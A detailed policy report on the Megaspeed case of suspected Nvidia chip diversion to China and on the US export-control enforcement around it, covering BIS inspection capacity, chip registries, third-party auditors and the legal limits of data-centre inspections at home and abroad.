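According to Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, summarised in *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. A US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start on that date, but the Trump administration scrapped it.

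### The June 2025 check and Nvidia's stop on sales

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the next steps as the Commerce and Justice departments described them in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive.

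The statement does not include their findings. Interviews and office files can help establish who runs a company, but most of Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Singapore's police have no authority. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. According to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia: Tiada bukti cip ke M'sia dilencong ke China*, Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that chips sent to Megaspeed were still in their boxes, and that his staff had the impression the company did not want them to inspect some of the chips. Nvidia was right to treat that reluctance as a reason to stop selling. But BIS had seen unopened boxes nine months earlier and told Nvidia of its concerns.

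The stop also seems to have been incomplete. According to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*, Malaysian trade records for November 2025 list at least 17,544 GB300 processors going to Megaspeed, with a total value of about $787 million. Some of these may have been older orders. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has asked whether Nvidia's list covered Speedmatrix and another subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) notes that Commerce did not address this in its statement. A supplier's blacklist achieves little if server builders can keep filling orders from a subsidiary with a different name.

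### What Nvidia counted

Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites several times in 2025. After a visit in October, it said it had "found no evidence of diversion" and described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud. In mid-November, it said the chips its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were where they were supposed to be.

Bloomberg compared this with the customs records, which showed imports of 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion by November 2025. More than half of the chips (over 68,000) were from the Blackwell family. Inventory details that Nvidia shared with US officials listed only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centres. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's tally of its partners' sales to Megaspeed was 50,000 chips too low.

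That second error is more serious. If the expected figure is 50,000 too low, a count can match it while 50,000 chips are somewhere else. Nvidia later said it had also inspected warehouses holding the missing hardware, but would not disclose how many chips were in them. By mid-December it said it had located "substantially" all of the products. In October 2026 Jensen Huang went further and said Nvidia had "counted every one", according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*. He may be right, but nobody outside Nvidia can check the count without knowing the number of chips.

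Power capacity gives a rough check on where the chips could have been running. The 136,000 chips would need about 170 to 240 megawatts, excluding cooling, if they were installed in eight-chip servers drawing 10 to 14 kilowatts each. Megaspeed's largest site by far, in a hall run by Bridge Data Centres, had 68.4 megawatts set aside. Unless the smaller sites together had much more power than that, a large share of the chips must have been in storage or somewhere else.

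In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that another cloud firm, Zenlayer, had taken over all of Megaspeed's capacity. Thousands of servers would have had to move or change hands, so this should have prompted an immediate recount. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026), Nvidia declined to comment on whether it knew of the change or had recently visited Megaspeed's operations there.

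In December 2025, Megaspeed cited visits by BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry as evidence of its compliance. Eleven months later, the ministry said that its visits were routine monitoring and did not mean it had cleared the company, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Inspectors could avoid this problem by stating in writing which chips they checked and when.

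### From investigation to blacklist

BIS could have restricted Megaspeed's access to American technology without waiting for a criminal case, but its investigation stalled. In the late summer of 2025, Nvidia's general counsel contacted Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, about the investigation. In the following weeks, BIS staff learned that they had to send requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, according to Bloomberg reporting in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Late that year, the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work. BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that the order of events does not establish that Nvidia's contact with Kessler caused the transfer of the case.

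Singapore also had trouble getting information for its own 2025 investigation, saying it had received "limited information or assistance" from its American counterparts, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, more than two years after the visit to the boxes. The six include Megaspeed's owner, Swiftdata, as well as Speedmatrix and Apex. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, called its listing an error, and promised to challenge it.

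By then the listing added less than it would have a year earlier, because sales to Megaspeed in Malaysia and Singapore had needed a licence since 19 November. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that BIS will now presume against granting one. McGuire objected that Commerce had left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and that Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware answers convincingly that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. A more practical worry is that the listing apparently leaves out PT Megaspeed International. All seven listed companies are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, and its name is that of an Indonesian company. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a subsidiary does not automatically inherit its parent's listing.

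### A serial number in Shanghai

Four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that restricted Blackwell hardware was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed. Its reporters had traced one rack through records unrelated to export controls, without using a chip registry.

The reporters started with a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from a Shanghai bank to a Chinese firm, Shanghai Shuoyao. The firm had pledged as collateral a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The bank's filings gave the rack's serial number. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, the reporters entered that number in a public warranty database, which identified the maker as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, and returned a matching model name.

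The warranty database did not identify the buyer, and Gigabyte at first declined to. On 30 November Gigabyte said that it had supplied the rack as a sample to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, under an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that Gigabyte, which has not named the customer, has asked it to explain and will stop supplying it if Gigabyte confirms a breach.

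Loan filings are unusually good evidence of who holds a chip because borrowers have less reason to lie to a bank than smugglers have to lie to customs. A borrower who gives a false serial number risks losing the loan, and the bank needs to be able to find the equipment if the borrower stops paying. BIS could search new filings regularly and ask manufacturers who first bought each machine. But the filings cover only hardware used as collateral, and they can omit serial numbers, as happened with 32 H200 servers that another firm, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed at the same site. More borrowers may omit them now that the method is public.

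Reuters found a larger but vaguer set of records in a Chinese central-bank credit registry. According to Head Topics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), companies linked to Alice Huang had pledged or leased up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million. One deal covered 1,024 chips with a combined speed of 989 petaflops. That is nearly 10^15 operations per second per chip, about the speed of an H100. This suggests the chips were H100s, but they could also have been H800s, which are equally fast and which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until late 2023. The records do not establish whether the chips were banned or how they entered the country.

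Another lead came from customs data, which recorded an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai Kezhan in May 2025. The goods were labelled "storage chassis", but they cost $264,108 each, far too much for storage chassis, and their product code was the one for computing servers.

Several facts connect the Shanghai site to Megaspeed. In a 2024 presentation to investors, Megaspeed used a picture of the project to illustrate what it called its largest data centre. Shuoyao says that it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that the relationship is "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Megaspeed's former parent, 7Road, holds a stake in Kezhan. But Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted Nvidia hardware there, and nothing published so far identifies Gigabyte's Malaysian customer as Speedmatrix.

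### Which checks might have mattered

As of early December 2026, the US criminal investigation is still open. Megaspeed has said that Singapore's investigation ended without action against it, but the Home Affairs Ministry says it is still investigating the company and six people. Police, however, found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations. Malaysian customs officers are checking whether any of the chips left Malaysia.

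The most promising missed opportunity came in the autumn of 2024. If BIS had recorded the serial numbers on the boxes and returned a month later, it would have learned whether the servers were running, still in storage or gone. Nvidia could have held back further orders in the meantime. Neither step required new law or technology. Speedmatrix had bought about $1 billion of hardware by then, so on the published figures more than three-quarters of Megaspeed's $4.6 billion in imports came later.

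A stricter check in November 2023 of who ran Megaspeed could have achieved more, since it would have come before the first chip arrived. It is also less certain to have worked, because the ownership filings were in order and Nvidia might have accepted the same answers even if it had taken four weeks instead of four days. Extending the "no sell" list to every subsidiary and server builder would have been simpler, but could have stopped only what came after June 2025.

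All of this assumes that chips were diverted. If Megaspeed's chips are all in Southeast Asia, Nvidia's inspectors were right, and a pause in 2024 would have denied an honest customer billions of dollars' worth of equipment during a shortage. The case also cannot be used to estimate how often such checks miss diversion, because Megaspeed drew attention through its size, and inspectors would probably never have visited a buyer of 300 chips.

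Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. The inventory could settle much of the argument if the firm records serial numbers and BIS then compares them with the shipping records of Aivres and the other sellers and tests a random sample of the machines.

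## The burden on agencies, registries and companies

A return visit to Megaspeed's boxed servers in the autumn of 2024 would have taken two inspectors about a week. Annual visits to hundreds of data centres would require a permanent staff. Most of that staff would have to come from BIS, which also polices other exports, from firearms to aircraft parts.

### What BIS has to work with

In mid-2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 export control officers abroad, posted to ten cities. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* records more than 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries over the previous fiscal year, for all controlled goods. Grunewald writes in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a March 2026 proposal from IAPS, that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that BIS probably made very few routine checks on chips.

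BIS has since grown and has asked for much more. The later figures below come mainly from Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), the under secretary's July testimony to Congress.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
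| Officers abroad | 12 (mid-2025) | 25 | 65 |

The request would bring BIS to 1,077 positions in total. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* mistakenly gives that figure as the increase. Kessler described 370 new enforcement posts and 38 technical ones, so even with the 40 posts for tariff investigations that Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* lists, the increase is about 450.

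Inspectors refer any problems they find to BIS's criminal investigators, who are already overloaded. According to a budget document, field agents had an average of 23 cases each in 2025, though the average is 26 in the document's summary. Agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations had between six and ten. BIS said that 193 more agents would bring its average down to that range. It had about 150 agents at the time, so the extra staff would have meant roughly ten cases each if the number of cases stayed the same, but more inspections would produce more cases. The whole enforcement unit ultimately grew by only 52 posts.

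Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS's long-run average supports his claim, since each agent has brought in over $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012, about seven times the cost of a new enforcement post. However, much of that came from a few huge settlements, including $1.19 billion from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In fiscal 2024, civil penalties and criminal fines totaled under $12 million, or less than $80,000 per agent.

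Fines are a poor measure of inspections. A visit that finds every chip in place produces no fine, and a Kuala Lumpur reseller that has shut down can't pay one. The big recent settlements that Kessler cited were with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, which are large companies with a business to protect. If Congress judged BIS by its fines, officials would have a reason to pursue companies like those and neglect chip buyers in Johor.

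### What Congress has approved

Congress has enacted none of the increase. On 13 May, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) voted 32 to 28 to approve a bill that includes the full $450 million, according to its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a bill on 12 November that includes $414.2 million, according to its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

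In the meantime BIS is operating under a stopgap law that holds most spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, as Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains. On 2 December lawmakers were working on an extension into late March, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. By then half the fiscal year will be over, and Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, will have a say in the final figure. Both committees' bills would nearly double the budget, so a large increase is likely. But BIS would still have to recruit, train and post the new officers, and few could start work abroad before late 2027.

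### Staff plans and the licence backlog

BIS counts its tasks, such as 1,509 end-use checks in 2023, but not the hours they take, so nobody can work out how many site visits funding for 40 more officers would produce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS had not written a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model for a 2024 assessment, but it did not provide the model. The Commerce Department has agreed to write a long-term plan.

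The Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS was not effectively monitoring certain post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong, according to Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*. BIS accepted the finding and says it is correcting the problem.

Licensing is under more strain than enforcement. Annual licence applications rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, to 37,943, while the unit that handles them went from 217 posts to 218 in 2024. Applications per post rose from about 114 to 174. The November 2026 rule adds applications for chips going to five more countries. Mondaq points out that the 2027 request contains nothing to reduce the backlog. The 38 new engineers would mainly support enforcement cases.

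The backlog matters for rechecking buyers because a licence is the easiest place to require a buyer to accept visits and report a new owner. BIS staff have to write those conditions, read the reports and notice when one is missing, because a condition that nobody follows up on burdens only honest buyers.

### Visiting 500 sites

Suppose BIS wanted to visit 500 data centres abroad once a year. Two inspectors might each spend five days on a site, with two days in the hall and three on preparation, travel and the report. Both the number of sites and the time per visit are assumptions. Two days in the hall would be enough for the roughly 300 random checks that can detect a 1% loss.

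500 sites × 1 visit × 2 inspectors × 5 days = 5,000 inspector-days

At 200 working days a year, that is 25 full-time inspectors.

| Sites | Visits to each per year | Inspector-days | Full-time inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 500 | 1 | 5,000 | 25 |
| 500 | 2 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 500 | 4 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 100 |

BIS has 25 officers abroad, so annual visits would take all their time and leave nobody to check other controlled goods. The 40 extra officers it has requested could cover the visits with 15 to spare. Quarterly visits would need more officers than BIS would have even with those 40.

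The cost is modest by comparison. In the 2026 request, 226 enforcement posts cost $106 million, or about $470,000 each. At that rate, 25 inspectors would cost $11.7 million a year, which is about 5% of BIS's 2026 budget and roughly $23,000 per visit. Officers abroad probably cost more than the average post, but even twice as much would be affordable. Keeping the inspectors' time free from other work would be harder than funding them.

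The table also leaves out the follow-up work when inspectors find a problem. If they found chips missing on one visit in ten, or 50 visits, and tracing the chips took another 20 inspector-days each time, the work would occupy five more inspectors. If half of those discrepancies became criminal cases, the 25 cases would equal the current caseload of one BIS agent, or of three or four FBI agents.

### Running a chip registry

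Running a registry, unlike inspecting, mostly involves matching records, which computers do cheaply. Staff handle the records that fail to match.

If a registry covers a million new chips in a year, the designer registers each one, and each is then sold three times. If the buyer and seller both report each sale and the operator reports the installation, the registry receives eight million entries, which an ordinary database can handle. The table gives estimates of the work left for people, assuming that 2,000 companies hold the chips at 500 sites. The repair rate of 0.45% a year was measured at one American centre. The other numbers are guesses chosen to show how the work divides.

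| Problem | Assumption | Cases a year | Hours per case | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed transfers | 15,000 shipments of 200 chips; 2% don't match | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Corrections after repairs | 4,500 replacements; a tenth misreported | 450 | 0.5 | 225 |
| Gaps in annual counts | A fifth of the sites | 100 | 16 | 1,600 |
| Ownership alerts | All holders screened quarterly; 5% of searches flagged | 400 | 6 | 2,400 |
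| False location alarms | Four outages at each site | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Total | | 3,250 | | 7,425 |

At 1,600 working hours a year, that is four or five people, plus programmers and managers.

The result depends heavily on the last row, which counts each outage as one event. If staff instead spent ten minutes on every chip that failed a daily check, and 0.1% of a million chips failed each day, the registry would need 38 people for false alarms alone. Good software for grouping alarms would therefore save more work than slightly reducing the number of chips.

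A worldwide registry would be larger. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that total doubled in a year and all the new chips were B300s, each rated at about 3.4 times an H100, the registry would add roughly 6.5 million chips and 52 million entries that year. It would need about 30 staff if every row of the table grew in proportion. The rows probably wouldn't all grow that much, because much of the growth would come from bigger sites, and staff would still have only one operator to telephone for a site with 100,000 chips.

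### Why verifying owners takes longer

A chip registry compares two reports about an object with a unique number. But a company register that verifies owners has to judge whether the person named on a form controls the business, and the evidence may be in a private agreement or in another country.

The British register has more than five million companies. If staff spent two hours checking the owners of each, the job would take over 6,000 people a full year. Nearly all of that work would go on firms such as hairdressers and plumbers that will never buy an AI chip.

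Checking only the 2,000 chip holders in the example would be far more manageable. If each had a chain of owners in three countries, and each country took two hours to check, the work would take 12,000 hours, or a year's work for between seven and eight people. But a company register doesn't know which firms hold chips, and its staff can't inspect filings abroad, so the chip registry or BIS should do these checks. They need company registers to give them quick access to the filings and notify them automatically when a chip holder's entry changes.

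Difficult cases could still make the workload exceed the estimate. If 20 of the 400 ownership alerts each took two weeks of full-time work to resolve, they would add 1,600 hours, which is another full-time post.

### Who could share the work

Exporters already identify their customers, so repeating the ownership search every quarter would add little to their work. They also have the order history and a salesperson who can call the buyer. But an exporter sees only its own customers and has a commercial reason to accept a convenient answer.

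Operators can do the counting most cheaply because their staff are in the building every day. They can photograph racks, report repairs and supply power logs. Their reports help to find mistakes and give inspectors specific claims to test, but a dishonest operator will report whatever will satisfy BIS. The same problem affects the certificates in which buyers state how they will use the goods. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) describes these as essentially self-representations, which an auditor has to corroborate from other sources.

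Foreign agencies have powers on their own territory that BIS lacks. Malaysia has 55 working data centres, and its trade ministry could do the routine visits there, since it can reach a data hall in Johor without a flight or a diplomatic request. But Malaysia's government also wants data centre investment, so BIS would have reason to choose some of the serial numbers to check and join a few of the visits.

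Software could handle much of the paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where companies upload licences, invoices and customer checks. Language models would do much of the first review, and BIS staff would then read the high-risk files. This should work well for finding inconsistencies, such as an invoice for 800 chips against a licence for 600, but it would miss a forged invoice that matched the licence.

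BIS would need better databases first. GAO found that information about licence applicants was spread across several classified and unclassified systems, and that officials in other departments could not easily access the reports BIS writes on foreign buyers. Some officials had recommended refusing an application just to start a dispute, because that would give them the full file. A new platform would make this worse if it were another separate system.

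### Private auditors and who pays them

The most ambitious way to add capacity is to create a market in inspections. Under Grunewald's proposal, importers of certain goods would have to hire a BIS-accredited audit firm. The auditor would visit sites, check the chips and report suspected violations. BIS would approve each firm's audit plan and could penalise a firm that failed to carry it out. Applicants could include accounting firms, manufacturers, new specialist firms, and inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas.

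BIS could require an auditor as a licence condition, or offer a licence exception to buyers who used one. The exception looks better for both BIS and buyers, since it would reward buyers for accepting inspections and shorten the licence queue.

Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the price of the chips. BIS would need six to 14 people to run the scheme.

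Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so the estimate allows about $3,000 per visit. That might pay for two local inspectors for a day or so, but not for ten inspector-days, equipment to test whether servers are real, or much travel. Grunewald treats the figure as an upper bound because competition should bring costs down, but competition could also lead to short visits that only check labels. At the $23,000 per visit estimated above for BIS, the annual cost would be nearly $20 million per million chips. This is eight times as much but only 0.04% of the purchase price, so the scheme can afford proper inspections and should budget for them.

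The main weakness of outside inspection is that the company under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. An auditor that reports missing chips may lose the customer, and other customers may hear about it. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) recommends a permanent role for outside inspectors and discloses that the consultancy has an interest in the outcome. The paper leaves open questions about accreditation, conflicts of interest, dependence on a few large auditors and legal liability.

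Clothing brands use private auditors on a large scale to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the same person had audited the factory before. Factories were not randomly assigned to these arrangements, so other differences may explain part of the gap, but a conflict of interest would produce a gap in the same direction.

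Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, found that a global clothing brand's own auditors recorded more violations than outside auditors did. A clothing brand is the factory's customer and can take its orders elsewhere, but Nvidia is the supplier and loses a sale if it finds a problem, so the finding does not justify having Nvidia audit its own customers. For the same reason, BIS should not accredit manufacturers to audit buyers of their own chips.

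*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that points to a better arrangement. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. They later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

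Chip importers could pay into a similar fund in proportion to the number of chips they held. BIS would assign the auditors, rotate them and repeat a share of their visits without warning. If it repeated 5% of 840 visits a year, two inspectors could manage the 42 rechecks. These rechecks matter more than penalties for skipping an audit plan, because an auditor could complete every visit on the plan and still photograph 1,000 dummy servers.

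### What the checks would cost companies

The cost of being checked is trivial for a large operator, but a small one has to spread the cost of the same visit, paperwork and staff over far fewer chips. The table assumes that each chip costs $30,000 and earns $2 an hour for 60% of the year, and that a compliance officer costs $100,000 a year.

| Chips | Purchase value | One $23,000 visit, as a share of value | One compliance officer, as a share of annual income |
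|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 million | 0.8% | 10% |
| 1,000 | $30 million | 0.08% | 1% |
| 10,000 | $300 million | 0.008% | 0.1% |

Merbau Cloud, with 1,000 chips when it started, could afford both occasional visits and a full-time employee to file transfer reports, screen customers and answer alerts. A university spin-off with 100 chips could afford the visits but would struggle to pay the employee. It could instead buy a few hours a month from a specialist firm, or BIS could offer a free form that took an afternoon a year to complete. Location checks would add almost nothing to either company's costs, since the software costs a few dollars per chip.

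Delay can cost a buyer far more than an inspection. On the same assumptions, 1,000 chips earn about $876,000 a month, so a buyer that waits an extra month for a licence loses as much income as 37 visits would cost. Many honest companies would presumably accept an annual visit in return for a quick and predictable licence. BIS has not offered that bargain since it abolished the data centre programme in November, and with its present backlog it could not issue licences quickly and predictably.

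### Reducing the number of checks

The simplest way to spare small firms is to exempt those below a certain number of chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a threshold for the chip-hours a customer rents in a quarter, in addition to their 12-month threshold for chip purchases. They would revise it as chips improve, because a fixed limit would cover a growing number of ordinary customers.

Fully exempting small holders would invite smugglers to buy through many small companies, each just below the threshold. Small holders should still register their chips and face an occasional random check, but only holders above the threshold should need annual visits and quarterly ownership searches. The threshold should apply to all the chips under one owner, combined.

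BIS could also sort the same 500 sites by risk, for example into three groups, and keep some visits in reserve for events such as takeovers and missing chips.

| Sites | How often BIS visits | Visits a year | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 high-risk | Twice a year | 100 | 1,000 |
| 150 medium-risk | Every two years | 75 | 750 |
| 300 low-risk | One in ten each year, chosen at random | 30 | 300 |
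| Any site, after an event | As needed | 40 | 400 |
| Total | | 245 | 2,450 |

This would take 12 or 13 inspectors instead of 25, even with twice as many visits to the riskiest sites as before. But inspectors would visit a low-risk site only once every ten years on average. That is acceptable only if remote checks cover the years between visits and BIS can tell which sites are low-risk.

A buyer's size and official status are poor guides to its risk, since a scheme that treated either as reassuring would have put Megaspeed in the low-risk group. Better reasons for a low rating are that inspectors tested working chips on a previous visit, that BIS has identified the buyer's ultimate owners, and that the power capacity matches the number of chips.

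The rating should also expire when the facts behind it change. If Merbau passed an inspection in March and a Shenzhen company bought it in June, BIS should move it to the high-risk group that day. This takes BIS almost no work if the registry receives the ownership alert and the software changes the rating automatically. The visit that follows would take ten inspector-days, so the plan needs to keep some inspector time in reserve.

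## Privacy, confidentiality and the legal limits of inspection

BIS has no right to enter a building in Malaysia unless Malaysia agrees, so having enough inspectors to visit Merbau Cloud every year would not guarantee access to its hall. Even in the United States, a business can usually refuse entry to an inspector until a judge has approved the visit. Inspectors who do get in may see far more than they need to, such as the records of the hospital group that rents Merbau's servers.

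### Entering a data centre in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court confirmed that this protection extends beyond homes and police searches to businesses and routine inspections. A workplace safety inspector had asked to see the working areas of a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner asked for a warrant, the inspector had none, and the Court held that the owner could refuse the inspection.

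The Court made this kind of warrant fairly easy to get. The agency only has to show that it chose the firm by reasonable standards, not that it suspects the firm of anything. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the visit can still be a surprise. The Court also expected most owners to let inspectors in without a warrant.

No US court appears to have applied this ruling, or the others below, to an AI data centre, so how they would apply to one is an inference. Under *Barlow's*, BIS could probably get a warrant for a site in Virginia that it had picked by lot or by a written risk score. It would have more trouble getting one if an official had picked the site on a hunch. The export control statute (*§ 4820. Enforcement* in the U.S. Code) already lets the Commerce Department inspect and search controlled goods. BIS would not need a warrant to listen to a technician who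 reported that 40 servers were missing, because the Court held that the government may use what employees see in their ordinary work.

In a few closely regulated industries, inspectors need no warrant at all. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard that took cars apart for their parts. Police officers asked for the owner's licence and his record of vehicles and parts, and he had neither. They copied identification numbers from items in the yard and checked them against a police computer, which showed that some were stolen. A chip inspection would go much the same way. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant:

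1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The law is an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

A law on AI chips could probably meet all three conditions that *New York v. Burger* (1987) sets for warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses. The government has a national security interest, servers can leave a building overnight, and Congress could confine inspectors to data halls and serial numbers. It is harder to argue that running a data centre is a closely regulated business. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. *Burger* leaves room for new ones, quoting an earlier ruling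 that it would be absurd to exclude nuclear power merely because the industry was young. But the Court refused to add hotels in *Patel*, partly because most of the rules they follow also apply to other businesses, as is largely true of American data centres today.

Congress could not solve this just by passing an inspection law. In a 2024 case about a Kansas law on pet breeders and kennels, a federal appeals court read *Patel* to mean that an inspection rule cannot by itself make an industry closely regulated, because every such rule would then justify itself. The court also revived a claim that Kansas may not require owners to give up their Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence, as the Animal Legal & Historical Center notes, but it did not decide whether the claim was right. Until a court decides that question, a chip licence that let BIS search an American site at any time would be legally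 riskier than one that required BIS to go to a judge whenever the owner objected.

### Tracking without entering

Location checks can count as searches even if nobody enters the building. Maine requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry a GPS device that records their position every minute they are in the water, including on private trips. In *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), the First Circuit federal appeals court applied the *Burger* conditions and upheld the rule. CAI's *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats* (2025) quotes the court's finding that the searches were "minimally intrusive" and applied across the industry without official discretion. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2026, according to AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. Its refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse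 it.

A chip that reports its rough position from a fixed building reveals much less about anyone's life than a tracked boat does. But the lobstermen who challenged Maine's tracking rule had conceded that theirs was a closely regulated industry, and the appeals court held them to that concession. Mealey's *Dismissal Of Lobsterman's Constitutional Challenge To Maine Tracking Rule Upheld* (2025) says the court decided the issue, which makes the case look like a better precedent for chips than it is. A data centre operator would dispute that its industry is closely regulated.

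The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could now copy the scheme and track a regulated industry indefinitely with no judge involved. This is a reasonable worry for firearms dealers and mines, but to track data centres an agency would first have to show that they are a closely regulated industry, a point the lobstermen conceded about their own.

### Asking for the customer list

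*Patel* is also the closest precedent for a cloud provider's list of customers. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could get six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court voted five to four to strike down the duty to show the register on demand, because a hotelier had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before facing punishment. It did not question the duty to keep the register.

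By analogy with *Patel*, Congress could require American cloud providers to keep a current list of large customers and let BIS demand it by administrative subpoena, a written order that an agency can issue without a judge's approval or evidence of a violation. A provider that objected could ask a judge to cancel the subpoena before any penalty applied, though the Court expected such objections to be rare. If BIS feared that the provider would edit the list before the hearing, *Patel* suggests that officers could secure it until then.

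### Entering a data centre abroad

The Fourth Amendment gives Merbau no protection in Johor. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not apply when US officials search property abroad owned by a foreigner with no significant ties to the United States. Malaysian law does protect Merbau, and under international law one country's officials may not search in another without that country's consent.

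The US statute allows investigations abroad only when they are "consistent with applicable law". BIS's own regulations are worded more broadly and let its officers search any vehicle or ship, "inside or outside of the United States", to find out whether controlled goods are being moved. But without Malaysia's permission, an American officer who stopped Merbau's lorry on its way to the port would probably be breaking Malaysian law.

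A visit to Johor therefore needs several permissions. The Malaysian government has to accept the inspectors, Merbau has to show them its servers, and the operator that leases Merbau the hall has to open the building. Other tenants may keep servers in locked cages in the same room, and Merbau cannot consent on their behalf.

BIS can get the buyer's permission in advance by making it a licence condition. Companies in the general Validated End User programme, which pre-approves foreign buyers, already agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A condition for chip buyers should also require the operator's written agreement, because a buyer like Merbau does not control who enters the site. These commitments do not bind the Malaysian government, so BIS has to negotiate each visit unless the United States has a standing arrangement with Malaysia.

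The Chinese government has used its control over visits to delay them. BIS arranges its checks in China through the Ministry of Commerce, under a 2004 understanding, and for years the ministry could stall a check by not scheduling it. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, if a host government has prevented a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a listed company, and they need a signed statement from it before shipping goods that require no licence. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

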